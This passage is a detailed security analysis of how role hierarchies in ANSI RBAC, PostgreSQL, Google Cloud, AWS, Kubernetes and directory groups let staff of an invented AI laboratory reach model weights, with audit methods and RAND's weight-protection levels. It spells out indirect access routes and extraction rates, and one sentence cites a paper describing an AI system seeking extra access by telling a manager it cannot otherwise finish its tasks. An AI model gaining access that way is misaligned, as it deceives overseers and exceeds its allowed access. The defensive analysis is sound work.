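The static check in the ANSI standard can miss violations. The standard allows a user assignment or a new link between roles only if all constraints still hold afterwards, but its formula for assigning a user adds the person only to the role the administrator named, not to the roles below it. Suppose the Director role was empty when the laboratory created its constraint. Assigning someone to it would violate the constraint, but the formula would not count the new director among the infrastructure engineers or key custodians. The formula for adding a link has the same error with the senior role's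 members.

A product that followed the formulas instead of the accompanying text would accept both changes. The laboratory can test for this by creating an empty role above two conflicting roles and assigning a dummy user to it. The product should refuse the assignment.

Nyanchama and Osborn describe a more direct check in *The Role Graph Model and Conflict of Interest*. Administrators can declare that two permissions conflict, and no role that people use may then contain both, either directly or by inheritance. The software checks this whenever someone creates a role, adds a permission or adds a link between roles. If S and K conflicted, it would reject the Director role regardless of how membership worked. It would still need a separate check for users with several roles, since one person could get S from one role and K from another.

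No such check can detect that two accounts belong to the same person. Sandhu and colleagues warn that constraints work only if each person has a single user identity. A director with a second account for emergencies could get S through one account and K through the other.

### Roles with no common senior

An administrator can also restrict the hierarchy itself, whoever belongs to it. Sandhu and colleagues propose a constraint that two roles may have no common senior:

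there is no role *r* with *r* ≥ r₁ and *r* ≥ r₂

This is stricter than ANSI's static rule, which allows a Director role with no members. If the laboratory applied it to Infrastructure Engineer and Key Custodian, nobody could create a role above both, even for later use. Sandhu and colleagues recommend such constraints where several administrators can change the hierarchy and a chief security officer wants to limit what they do.

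They did not think the rule should always accompany mutual exclusion, because an organisation may accept a senior role that combines two otherwise conflicting ones. Kuhn's model does require the rule. Nyanchama and Osborn reached the same result independently, with one exception. Their hierarchies always include a top role, MaxRole, which contains every permission, but nobody may belong to it if any permissions or roles conflict. The laboratory's Director has all six permissions, so under their rules that role could exist only without members.

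The two models differ over which junior roles conflicting roles can share. Kuhn allows shared juniors, such as a hospital's employee role. Nyanchama and Osborn allow only the role at the bottom, which contains the permissions everyone has. They reason that any other shared junior would give two conflicting roles a permission in common. Infrastructure Engineer and Key Custodian satisfy both models, because the only junior they share is Employee. If the laboratory wanted to separate its pretraining engineers from a new group of evaluation engineers, and both roles inherited from Researcher, Kuhn's model would allow this but Nyanchama and Osborn's would not.

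Chen shows that Crampton's neutral permissions can make a common senior safe to activate. Two sensitive permissions, *p* and *q*, must have no effective role in common:

RE(*p*) ∩ RE(*q*) = ∅

If the laboratory made K neutral, K's only effective role would be Key Custodian. S would remain upward, and its effective roles would be Infrastructure Engineer, Checkpoint Storage Operator, Infrastructure Manager and Director. No role is effective for both permissions, so Director could keep all three branches without containing both. But a director could still activate Key Custodian in a separate session, so the change would satisfy a dynamic constraint but not a static one.

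Private roles never conflict with these rules, because no senior role inherits from them. If the laboratory split Key Custodian and moved K to the private role, it could make that role and Infrastructure Engineer mutually exclusive. The private role would have 3 authorized users and Infrastructure Engineer would have 29, with no overlap, and the directors would keep their links to all three branches.

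### The four methods compared

Private roles protect W best because they are the only one of the four methods that limits W to twelve people and needs only standard commands. In the table, the laboratory uses each method alone, applying the first three only to W and the constraint to the Infrastructure Engineer and Key Custodian roles.

| Method | People with W when only their assigned role is active | People who can get W by activating a role open to them | Roles | Directors have both S and K? | Main cost |
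|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private roles | 12 | 12 | 13 | Yes | Two extra roles, and twelve people to move |
| Blocked inheritance | 12 | 23, unless the product also blocks activation | 11 | Yes | The role diagram overstates who has W |
| Neutral permission | 12 | 23, or 12 with floors | 11 | Yes | Special software, and floors for 11 people |
| Separation-of-duty constraint | 23 | 23 | 11 | No | The directors lose the infrastructure or security branch |

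## How changes to a hierarchy leave access behind

Private roles and the other methods limit raw weight access (W) to the people who should have it, but only until someone edits the hierarchy or changes jobs. Undoing an edit does not always restore the access people had before it. In the invented laboratory's original hierarchy, one temporary link can raise the number of people with W from 23 to 83, and deleting that link can leave other unwanted access in place.

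### Four editing commands

ANSI defines four commands for editing a general hierarchy, three of which add to it. AddInheritance links two existing roles, while AddAscendant and AddDescendant create a new role directly above or below an existing one. A new role above Pretraining Engineer inherits W immediately, so its first member can read the checkpoint. A new role below starts with no permissions, but any that an administrator later assigns to it also pass to the engineers, leads and directors above.

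DeleteInheritance removes a link, provided that no other role lies between the two. If ≫ is the set of these immediate links, the standard's formula for the new hierarchy is:

new ≥ = (≫ \ {(senior role, junior role)})*

The asterisk means that the software works out the whole order again from the remaining links.

The standard has no special command for deleting a role from a hierarchy. The ordinary DeleteRole command removes the role's users and permissions, but its formula does not cover inheritance links. If someone deletes Pretraining Engineer, each product's developers have to decide whether Research Lead still inherits from Researcher.

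### A temporary link

Suppose the laboratory is moving its files to a new storage system and wants researchers to check that their results arrived intact. Storage operators can already open files there, so an administrator makes Researcher inherit from Checkpoint Storage Operator, intending to delete the link in two weeks. All 60 researchers gain W, which raises the number of people who have it from 23 to 83.

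The link also passes on permission to administer storage (S), which Checkpoint Storage Operator inherits from Infrastructure Engineer, so the number of people with S rises from 29 to 103. Of these, 76 can also submit jobs (J), so they could fine-tune a model and replace the original with the altered version. Before the migration, only the two directors could do that.

A product that supported only limited hierarchies would have refused the link, because Researcher already inherits from Employee.

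### Two ways to delete it

When the migration ends, the administrator runs DeleteInheritance to remove the inheritance link. A binding annex to the ANSI standard lets a product either keep or break the other links that the deleted link implied.

If the product preserves them, it removes only the pair Researcher ≥ Checkpoint Storage Operator. The researchers lose W and the total returns to 23, so the deletion appears to have worked. But the temporary link had added six pairs to the hierarchy, and five remain:

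- Researcher ≥ Infrastructure Engineer
- Pretraining Engineer ≥ Checkpoint Storage Operator
- Pretraining Engineer ≥ Infrastructure Engineer
- Research Lead ≥ Checkpoint Storage Operator
- Research Lead ≥ Infrastructure Engineer

The researchers therefore keep S, and the pretraining engineers and leads have a second path to W. Suppose the laboratory later withdraws W from Pretraining Engineer because it wants engineers to restart training runs through the job service. In the original hierarchy, this would leave nine people with W. After the migration, nobody loses W, because the eight engineers and six leads still inherit it from the storage operators. Removing the leftovers takes five more deletions.

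If the product follows the formula and breaks implied links, deleting the temporary link removes too much. During the migration, Researcher inherited from Employee through the two infrastructure roles, so its original direct link to Employee no longer counted as immediate. The formula starts from immediate links only, so it does not restore the direct link. The 74 researchers, engineers and leads lose the permissions all staff need, such as email. They would notice quickly, and an administrator in a hurry might restore their email by putting the temporary link back, which would give the researchers W again.

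| State of the hierarchy | People with W | People with S | People with Employee's permissions | People with W if Pretraining Engineer loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the migration | 23 | 29 | 118 | 9 |
| During the migration | 83 | 103 | 118 | 83 |
| After deletion, implied links preserved | 23 | 103 | 118 | 23 |
| After deletion, implied links broken | 23 | 29 | 44 | 9 |

Access may not end immediately after either kind of deletion. As defined, DeleteInheritance does not change open sessions, and the access-checking function tests each request only against the roles active in the session. A researcher who activated Checkpoint Storage Operator during the migration could therefore keep reading the checkpoint until that session ended. The laboratory should close such sessions itself.

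### Recording which links people created

Li and colleagues describe a company where Project Manager inherits from both Engineer and Quality Assurance. Shortly before a release, an administrator makes Engineer inherit from Quality Assurance so that engineers can help with quality assurance. When the administrator deletes that link after the release, a product that breaks implied links also removes Project Manager's link to Quality Assurance, which someone had created on purpose.

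Preserving implied links fails in the other example. The Architect role inherits from Engineer and gains Quality Assurance permissions only because engineers temporarily have them. Deleting the link between Engineer and Quality Assurance then removes those permissions from engineers but not from architects.

Li and colleagues trace both failures to the standard's storing only the resulting order, which does not show which links an administrator created and which the software inferred. They propose storing the created links separately and deriving the order from them. A product could still keep a copy of the derived order for speed. In the laboratory, the list of created links would grow from 12 to 13 and return to 12 after the deletion, restoring everyone's previous permissions.

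In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that administrators can handle temporary needs by other means, such as delegation, and doubted that the hierarchy should be changed temporarily. This is good advice for the migration. If five researchers could check the files for everyone, an administrator could assign those five to Checkpoint Storage Operator. The number of people with W would rise to 28 instead of 83, and removing the five assignments later would not change the hierarchy.

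But delegation does not solve the problem for permanent changes. A laboratory that reorganises its departments also has to delete links, including some that have stood for years. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu did agree that hierarchies deserved further investigation.

They also wrote that the standard retains implied links after a deletion. This matches only one of the annex's two options and contradicts the formula, which breaks them. A buyer therefore has to test what a product does. An administrator can create three empty roles, A, B and C, and try two sequences:

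| Sequence | Implied links preserved | Implied links broken | Created links stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link A to B and A to C, add B to C, then delete B to C | A still inherits from C | A no longer inherits from C | A still inherits from C |
| Link A to B, add B to C, then delete B to C | A still inherits from C | A no longer inherits from C | A no longer inherits from C |

The last column is the result a laboratory should want, because it restores the original hierarchy in both cases.

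### People who keep an old role

People can also keep access when the hierarchy stays the same. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper that applies personnel security to AI systems, describes privilege creep, in which employees gain access over time, sometimes because nobody cancels their old rights when they change roles. It adds that a malicious insider may seek more access, and that an AI system could do so by telling a manager it cannot finish its tasks otherwise.

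Suppose the laboratory promotes Ines from Pretraining Engineer to Research Lead. An administrator assigns her to the new role but forgets to remove her from the old one. This makes no difference in the original hierarchy, because leads inherit W anyway. If the laboratory later moves W to a private role and transfers everyone assigned to Pretraining Engineer into it, the other leads lose W but Ines keeps it.

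Her old role is easier to find than a leftover link because she is still listed as an assigned user of Pretraining Engineer. Removing her takes one command. The links left over from the migration affect 74 people but don't appear in anyone's list of assigned roles.

Tomas, another research lead, belongs to the Pretraining Engineer role only through inheritance. ANSI lets products differ on whether an administrator can remove someone from an inherited role. If the product does not allow it, the administrator has to change Tomas's assigned role or the hierarchy.

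### How much excess access organisations find

In September 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security published an audit of Customs and Border Protection (CBP). According to Bureaucracy Times' *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have System Access, OIG Finds* (2026), 3,697 employees transferred within the agency in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and 615 of them (17%) kept access they no longer needed. Of those, 531 came from the agency's most sensitive offices, including the Office of Intelligence. The auditors examined system data, interviewed officials and ran penetration tests, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*.

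Much of this excess access remained because supervisors recorded transfers late. CBP's software removed an employee's old access on the transfer date, but only if a supervisor had recorded the transfer by then. It did not remove access afterwards, because doing so might have deleted permissions that the employee needed for the new job. A record of which job each permission was for would have let the software distinguish the old job's permissions from the new job's.

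If the same rate applied to the laboratory, and two of the twelve people assigned W directly changed jobs each year, about one person every three years would wrongly keep W. A small laboratory might do better than a large agency, but it could do worse if it has less formal procedures.

People who leave can also keep their access too long. At CBP, 1,208 of 8,013 contractors who left still had active accounts after the agency should have disabled them. HSToday reports that at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, 75% of the former staff accounts that auditors examined stayed active after the person's last workday. The 75% figure may include accounts that stayed open only briefly.

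Access can also be too broad for people who have not moved. The US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) sampled 20 users of a financial system at one purchasing centre and found that all had access that was too broad. Of the 2,818 users who could see the centre's data, 91% did not work there.

The largest sample comes from two companies that sell security products and benefit if customers think they have a problem with permissions. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes a study, done with Oso, of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* explains that the 96% refers to permissions unused over 90 days, and that workers touched 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. Some of those unused permissions may still be needed. For example, a storage operator who restores a checkpoint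 twice a year might not use W for 90 days.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying software and measuring what programs need instead of what they use. The study covered 789 open-source applications made of small programs that run on Amazon's cloud, and compared the permissions each program's code required with those its developers had requested. It found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55, although much of the excess came from wildcards, which grant whole groups of permissions at once.

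When developers wrote one policy for all the programs in an application, the programs had about 96 times as many permissions as they needed, compared with 3.6 times when each program had its own policy. A role hierarchy can have a similar effect on staff, since a senior role includes permissions for several jobs whether or not its members do all of them. The study does not measure how often this happens among people.

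### Auditing who has W

Auditing W requires finding the roles that hold it directly, listing everyone authorized for those roles, tracing how each person gets W, and comparing the result with a list of approved people. Large financial firms call this kind of check an entitlement review, which Sinclair, Smith and colleagues studied in retail and investment banks.

The first step, listing the roles that hold W, may be the hardest, because the ANSI standard makes permission review optional. If a product cannot list them, the auditor has to check the access settings on every copy of the checkpoint, including backups and evaluation copies. In the laboratory, this check would identify Pretraining Engineer and Checkpoint Storage Operator. The AuthorizedUsers function, which the standard requires, would then list the 23 people authorized for those roles.

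The list of names does not reveal leftover links, since it contains the same 23 people before the migration and after a deletion that preserves implied links. The auditor also needs to trace every path to W. A path starts at a person's assigned role, follows immediate links downward and ends at a role that holds W directly, for example:

Director → Research Lead → Pretraining Engineer → W

Before the migration, the 23 people have 25 paths, because each director has two. During the migration, 83 people have 101 paths. After a deletion that preserves implied links, 23 people have 41 paths. The 16 extra paths belong to the pretraining engineers, leads and directors, and are the reason withdrawing W from Pretraining Engineer would not work.

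The standard does not require a function that lists the links between roles, but an auditor can check for leftover links with a test user. If the test user belongs only to Pretraining Engineer, the required AuthorizedRoles function should return only Pretraining Engineer, Researcher and Employee. If it also returns Checkpoint Storage Operator, the migration has left a link behind. Repeating this for all 11 roles reveals the whole hierarchy, but not which links an administrator created.

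The auditor then compares the names with the approved list:

people to remove or approve = people with W \ approved people

approvals to check = approved people \ people with W

If the laboratory has approved only the eight engineers and four storage operators, the first line lists 11 leads, managers and directors before the migration, and 71 people during it. The second line lists people who cannot do their work or whose approval is out of date. Someone other than the hierarchy's administrators should keep the approved list. It should not be compiled from the system's records, because it would repeat any errors in them.

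Organisations sometimes skip these reviews. *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the US Transportation Security Administration had not carried out annual reviews of account access, though it has since introduced monthly ones. Even a monthly review could miss a two-week migration, so the laboratory should also compare the names and paths before and after every edit to the hierarchy. If software did this before applying the edit, the administrator would see that the temporary link gives W to 60 more people.

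An audit should also cover anyone who can change roles, permissions or passwords, because they could give themselves W after the auditor has finished. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that all 76,000 users of CBP's network could reach a service account that could change passwords and permissions. Auditors also found more than 100 paths by which users could gain administrator permissions without authorisation. In a system like that, an auditor would learn little about who could read a file, even from an accurate list of authorised users.

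## Inheritance in databases, cloud platforms and clusters

An auditor tracing every path to raw weight access (W) has to know how each product passes on permissions, and products differ in how closely they follow the ANSI model. Apache Fortress, an open-source access management system, implements the ANSI standard. *What ANSI RBAC is*, from the Fortress documentation, describes roles that can inherit from several others, along with static and dynamic separation of duty. The invented laboratory could enter its 11 roles and 12 links in Fortress unchanged, and 23 people would have W.

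Other systems arrange files and other resources in a tree, like folders inside folders, and a role granted at one point applies to everything below it. A director can then get W even if no role is senior to any other, because the director's role was granted near the top of the tree and the checkpoint is further down.

### PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database. A laboratory is unlikely to use it to store a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes, but might use it to store a table of each checkpoint's location and access credentials. Anyone who can read that table effectively has W.

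Roles in PostgreSQL can be members of other roles. An administrator makes Research Lead senior to Pretraining Engineer by adding Research Lead as a member of Pretraining Engineer. A role can belong to several others and circular memberships aren't allowed, so roles form a general hierarchy much like ANSI's.

According to PostgreSQL's *Role Membership*, each membership has two options. INHERIT gives the member automatic use of the other role's privileges. SET lets the member switch to the other role, after which the session has that role's privileges instead of those of the login role. For Tomas, a research lead, the options on the link between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer have these effects:

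| INHERIT | SET | At login | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | He has W | He can switch to Researcher and work without W |
| Off | On | He does not have W | He can switch to Pretraining Engineer and get W |
| On | Off | He has W | He cannot switch to Researcher to work without it |
| Off | Off | He does not have W | He cannot get W through this link |

The first three rows match the general, activation-only and inheritance-only links that Joshi and colleagues describe. Both options are normally on, so an administrator who links the roles without specifying either gives W to Tomas as soon as he logs in. PostgreSQL keeps automatic inheritance as the default for compatibility with releases before 8.1. Under the SQL standard, roles inherit privileges automatically but users do not.

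Automatic inheritance stops at the first membership with INHERIT off. In the documentation's example, Joe belongs to a role called admin, and admin belongs to a role called wheel through a membership with INHERIT off. Joe has admin's privileges at login but not wheel's. Because SET is on for both memberships, he can still switch directly to wheel. If the laboratory turned off only INHERIT, its leads and directors could therefore still reach W with one command.

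To reduce the number of people with W to 12, the laboratory would have to turn off both options on Research Lead's membership in Pretraining Engineer and on Infrastructure Manager's membership in Checkpoint Storage Operator. As with activation-only links, it would also have to link both senior roles to the next role down so that those senior roles kept their other permissions.

In PostgreSQL, members of a role never inherit its SUPERUSER attribute, which exempts a role from permission checks, or its CREATEROLE attribute, which lets it create other roles. They have to switch to a role that has the attribute. Members do inherit ordinary privileges, including permission to read the table of credentials, unless an administrator turns INHERIT off, in which case they have to switch roles to use those too. Version 16 changed how role options work, according to Momjian's message to the project's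 developers, *pgsql*, so a laboratory should retest any commands it wrote for older versions.

### The resource tree in Google Cloud

Google Cloud rents out computing power and storage. A customer's resources form a tree, with an organization at the top, then folders, projects and individual resources such as buckets, which hold files. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* explains that a resource's effective policy combines the grants made on the resource itself with those it inherits from its parent:

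effective policy(*x*) = policy(*x*) ∪ effective policy(parent of *x*)

Access is the union of a resource's own policy and the policies it inherits, so a lower-level policy can only add grants. If a folder's policy lets a director read files, nobody can remove that access by editing the policy of a bucket inside the folder.

Google Cloud advises customers to make their resource hierarchy mirror their organisation. *About resource hierarchy* gives the example of granting each department head full ownership of the department's resources. A laboratory that did both would reproduce its management chart in its access permissions, and its head of research would own the project that contains the checkpoint. Google also advises customers to grant roles at the smallest scope needed. A laboratory can mirror its organisation and still follow this advice by arranging its folders by department without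 granting department heads roles on them.

Most roles in Google Cloud are simply bundles of permissions. The permission that corresponds to W is storage.objects.get, which lets a user read a file's contents. Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* lists the permissions in each role, and the names are a poor guide to which roles can read files:

| Role granted on a folder | Does the role include storage.objects.get? | Can its holder read a checkpoint in the folder? |
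|---|---|---|
| Storage Object Viewer | Yes | Yes |
| Storage Viewer | No | No |
| Viewer | No | Yes, by default |
| Storage Admin | Yes | Yes |

The laboratory treats storage administration (S) and W as separate permissions, but Storage Admin grants both. If the laboratory gave this role to its infrastructure engineers and everyone above them, all 29 people with S would be able to read the checkpoint, and the number of people with W would rise from 23 to 43. The laboratory could instead define a custom role, which would have to leave out both storage.objects.get and permission to change a bucket's policy, since an engineer who can change the policy can grant themselves read access.

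### From a grant to the file

The Viewer role is the most surprising entry in the table. Suppose Helena, one of the two directors, wants to keep an eye on research projects, and an administrator grants her Viewer on the Research folder. The folder contains a project called Frontier Training, where an engineer has created a bucket for the checkpoint. The bucket uses uniform bucket-level access, the setting Google recommends, which turns off separate access lists for individual files. Helena can then read the checkpoint as follows:

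1. The project inherits the folder's grant, so Helena has the Viewer role in Frontier Training.
2. When the engineer created the bucket, Cloud Storage automatically granted two roles on it to projectViewer, a label that stands for everyone with the Viewer role in the project. Storage Legacy Bucket Reader lets them list the files, and Storage Legacy Object Reader contains storage.objects.get.
3. Helena counts as a projectViewer, so she has both roles on the bucket. Tenable's *The Advanced Risk of Basic Roles In GCP IAM*, an analysis by a security company, reports that this applies to people who received Viewer on a folder or organization as well as on the project itself.
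4. Helena requests the file. Google Cloud looks for a rule that denies the request, finds none, and then finds that the bucket's policy allows it. The download begins.

Nobody granted Helena a role on the bucket itself. An auditor who looked up the Viewer role would find that it lets people list buckets but not read files, and the bucket's policy would not name her. *Disable the default assignment of roles/storage.legacyBucketReader to projectViewer*, a question on Google's user forum, shows such a policy, which lists only labels for the project's viewers, editors and owners. To find Helena, the auditor would also need permission to see the folder's policy.

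Without uniform access, viewers of a new bucket automatically get only the role that lists files. But each file can have its own access list, and the default lists often let viewers do more. Google Cloud warns that these lists do not appear among the policies in the tree, so an auditor has to check them separately.

This default affects outside companies and software accounts as well as directors. Tenable found that in May 2022 the guide to Prisma Cloud, a Palo Alto Networks security product, asked customers to give the product the Viewer role. A laboratory that agreed could have given an outside company access to its checkpoints. Tenable also found that Google automatically gave the Editor role to the default account that programs on its virtual machines use. Editors can read files by the same mechanism, so anyone who can run code on such a machine may be able to copy the weights.

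### Deny rules

The laboratory could close Helena's route by removing projectViewer from Storage Legacy Object Reader in the bucket's policy. But the next bucket would have the same default, and Helena would regain W if someone later granted her Storage Object Viewer on the folder. A deny rule blocks access through either the default or a later grant.

Google Cloud's *Deny policies* explains that Google Cloud checks these rules before any grants, and that a denied user cannot use the permission whatever roles the user has. The laboratory's rule would have four parts:

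- **Denied permission:** storage.objects.get
- **Denied users:** everyone
- **Exceptions:** a group containing the eight pretraining engineers and four storage operators, plus the accounts that the job service and training runs use
- **Attached to:** the Frontier Training project

Helena could then keep the Viewer role on the folder without being able to read the checkpoint. Unlike a prohibition in a role hierarchy, this rule can exempt the engineers. In Google's example, a company denies its engineering group certain permissions in one project but exempts a smaller group, whose members keep those permissions even if they also belong to the engineering group.

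Administrators can attach deny rules to organizations, folders and projects, but not to buckets. The checkpoint therefore needs its own project, or the rule would also stop researchers from opening evaluation reports stored beside it. If the laboratory has weights in several projects, it can tag those projects and attach one rule to the organization, with a condition that limits the rule to tagged projects. The rule would not cover copies in untagged projects.

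A project owner cannot easily lift the rule, because the Google Cloud roles that control deny policies can be granted only at the organization level. But anyone who can edit the exempt group can add a director to it.

Google Cloud also lets administrators set an expiry date on a grant. In the laboratory's storage migration, a two-week expiry date would have ended the researchers' access even if nobody had remembered to revoke it.

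### AWS roles

The cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) has no hierarchy of roles. AWS's *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity that anyone who needs it can assume. A user who assumes a role receives temporary credentials with the role's permissions. While using those credentials, the user gives up their own permissions, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. This resembles switching roles in PostgreSQL with INHERIT off.

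A research lead can still get W in two ways. The lead's own role may include s3:GetObject, the operation that reads a file, or the lead may have permission to assume the engineers' role. Each role has a trust policy that specifies who can assume it.

Roles can also assume other roles, which AWS calls role chaining. If Director may assume Research Lead, and Research Lead may assume Pretraining Engineer, Helena can reach W in two steps, although no role contains another's permissions. An auditor who compared only the roles' permissions would miss this path. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a one-hour limit for credentials obtained by chaining, which is still long enough to copy the weights.

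Users can narrow a session by supplying a session policy when they assume a role:

permissions in the session = permissions of the role ∩ permissions in the session policy

An engineer could use a session policy to monitor a training run with credentials that cannot read the weights. The session gets only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow, so the policy can never add a permission. But the engineer can also leave the policy out and get everything the role allows.

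An administrator can stop unwanted access by putting an explicit denial in the bucket's policy, which overrides any grant in a role. AWS gives an example that prevents everyone from deleting files in a bucket, including people who have assumed a role with permission to delete them. The laboratory would deny s3:GetObject to everyone except users of the engineers' and storage operators' roles. But anyone who can assume an exempt role gets its exemption, so the laboratory must also keep leads and directors out of those roles' trust policies.

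### Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a cluster of machines. It divides the cluster into namespaces, and an administrator can bind a role to a user or group in one namespace or in all of them. A binding that covers the whole cluster works like a grant at the top of Google's tree.

Kubernetes also has a form of inheritance between roles. Its *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that an aggregated ClusterRole selects other ClusterRoles by their labels, and Kubernetes copies their permissions into it. The built-in admin, edit and view roles work this way. If an administrator creates a role for reading checkpoint credentials and labels it for aggregation into admin, everyone with the admin role gains its permissions. Unlike an ANSI link, which names both roles, aggregation applies to any role with a matching label, including roles created after the senior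 role.

Software add-ons can use the same mechanism. KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, adds its permissions to the three built-in roles by default, though version 1.8 introduced an experimental setting that turns this off. If an administrator deletes permissions from an aggregated role, Kubernetes restores them, so the administrator has to edit or relabel the junior role instead.

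A lead can also get access to the weights without role aggregation. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. Its *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to create pods in a namespace implicitly gives access to the namespace's storage volumes and to its Secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys. The built-in edit role includes that permission. A lead who has the role in the training namespace can start a pod, open the checkpoint's volume and copy the files, although no rule in the role mentions checkpoints.

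If researchers submitted jobs by creating pods in the training namespace themselves, all 76 people who can submit jobs (J) would also have W, bringing the total with W to 83. The job service should instead create the pods for them, in a namespace where they don't have permission to create pods.

An example in the Kubernetes documentation, meant only to illustrate the syntax, gives a group called "manager" permission to read Secrets in every namespace. If a laboratory copied it and one of those Secrets held the credentials for checkpoint storage, every manager could access the model weights.

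Kubernetes has no deny rules, so the laboratory cannot cancel such a grant with an exception. It has to either remove the binding, or keep the weights and their credentials in a separate namespace and avoid bindings that cover the whole cluster. Members of the built-in group system:masters bypass permission checks, so removing bindings does not affect them.

Kubernetes stops people from assigning a role whose permissions they lack, so an ordinary administrator cannot expand their own access this way. As a result, whoever assigns the Pretraining Engineer role must either have W or hold a permission called bind. Someone with bind could assign the role to their own account, so the laboratory should count them among the people who can get W.

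### Groups inside groups

Companies often keep staff groups in a central directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, and grant access to groups instead of to individuals. Google Cloud recommends granting roles to groups because changing a group's members is easier than updating a policy. Kubernetes takes group names from whatever system logs users in.

Many directories allow one group to be a member of another, and members of the inner group usually get the outer group's permissions. If the laboratory puts a Managers group inside a Checkpoint Readers group, the managers can read the checkpoint. Reversing the nesting gives the engineers in Checkpoint Readers the managers' access and gives the managers nothing new. A Managers group that belongs to each team's group collects all of those groups' permissions, as the laboratory's Director role does.

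Nesting can also defeat a deny rule. Suppose the rule on Frontier Training exempts Checkpoint Readers, which has twelve members. An administrator adds the Managers group to Checkpoint Readers so that its eleven leads, managers and directors receive the team's announcements. If the cloud platform counts indirect members, 23 people have W again. The platform's log of policy changes would not include this change, because the administrator edited the directory and not the policy.

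The laboratory can avoid this by using separate groups for email and access, and allowing only named individuals in the access group. AWS enforces a similar rule for its user groups, which can contain users but not other groups.

### Where administrators can stop inheritance

| System | How a senior person can get W | Where an administrator can stop it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
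| Apache Fortress | A senior role inherits from a role with W | Move W to a private role | Someone later links a senior role to the private role |
| PostgreSQL | A senior role is a member of a role with W | Turn off both INHERIT and SET on the membership | Another chain of memberships leads to W |
| Google Cloud | A grant on a folder or organization reaches the bucket | Deny storage.objects.get on the project, with named exceptions | Someone adds managers to the exempt group |
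| AWS | The person assumes a role with W, directly or through a chain | Restrict the role's trust policy and deny other roles in the bucket's policy | An exempt role trusts a role that managers can assume |
| Kubernetes | An aggregated role collects the permission, or the person can create pods beside the checkpoint | Remove the aggregation label, and keep the weights in a separate namespace | A binding covers the whole cluster |
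| Directory groups | The managers' group belongs to a group with W | Allow only named individuals in the group with W | Someone who controls the group adds another member |

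## What AI developers disclose about staff access to weights

Outsiders cannot see which of these settings an AI developer uses or who belongs to its access groups, so they have to rely on what the company publishes, court documents, and what staff tell journalists. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, for its 2024 report on protecting model weights. The report gives detailed public guidance on what developers should do, but it is not evidence of what any of them does.

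### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most opportunistic professional hackers. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. Levels 4 and 5 are for state attackers, and level 5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a standard for companies to certify against.

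RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems where they can control and monitor access, because many other protections depend on this. At level 2, researchers may still copy weights to another server for their work, but the company must protect every copy equally and either prevent unprotected copies or search for them regularly. At level 3, staff can no longer make extra copies themselves.

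RAND also advises companies to reduce the number of people with authorised access, which it calls a critical part of limiting insider risk at level 3.

| Level | Who may have access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant groups of employees, each with the lowest privileges they need | A log records which account accessed the weights and when |
| 2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team concerned | Users confirm their identity with a hardware security key, and again after a short period such as 60 seconds |
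| 3 | People with a concrete need, up to fixed limits | Permissions expire unless renewed, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen |
| 4 | As at level 3 | Neither one person nor two can physically reach the stored weights without further approval |
| 5 | As at level 3 | Nobody works with the system alone |

The invented laboratory's original hierarchy could pass the staff-access tests at levels 1 and 2. At level 1, RAND suggests basing privileges on a few predefined roles, such as engineering and human resources. Roles this broad easily include people who don't need every permission. At level 2, a research lead would probably count as part of the development team. RAND notes that level 2 does not address insider threats, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

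Level 3 limits how many people may have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The laboratory has 23 people with raw weight access (W), three more than the limit of 20. With private roles, the number would fall to 12.

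A company can meet the limits even if some people with access don't need it. The limits are the same for companies of any size, so the laboratory could let 50 of its 118 staff work on an isolated network and still be within the limits. The requirement of a concrete need is stricter, but someone has to apply it to each person.

The number of people with access also matters when an interface restricts output. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take 1 GB of results a month from a server that holds the weights, and the company allows perhaps 50 accounts. RAND had models of a terabyte or more in mind, but a copy of the 166.7-billion-weight model described earlier, with four bits per weight, would be about 83 GB. One researcher would need almost seven years to extract it, but 50 researchers working together, or an attacker with all their accounts, could do it in less than two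 months. RAND also suggests limiting the server's total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which would prevent this.

The experts disagreed about how far to reduce access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces make the choice easier, because researchers can do more of their work without direct access.

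### Executives in RAND's recommendations

RAND's limits contain no separate allowance for executives, but RAND does give them a role in approving copies. At level 3, copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The executive does not need to be able to read the files to approve the copy.

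RAND also requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and warns companies to close any route around this rule, such as opening the files directly. Inheritance could create a similar route around approval for reading weights. Suppose the laboratory made its engineers request W for each task and get a second person's approval, but left the directors with permanent W through another branch. The most senior people would then be exempt from the approval rule.

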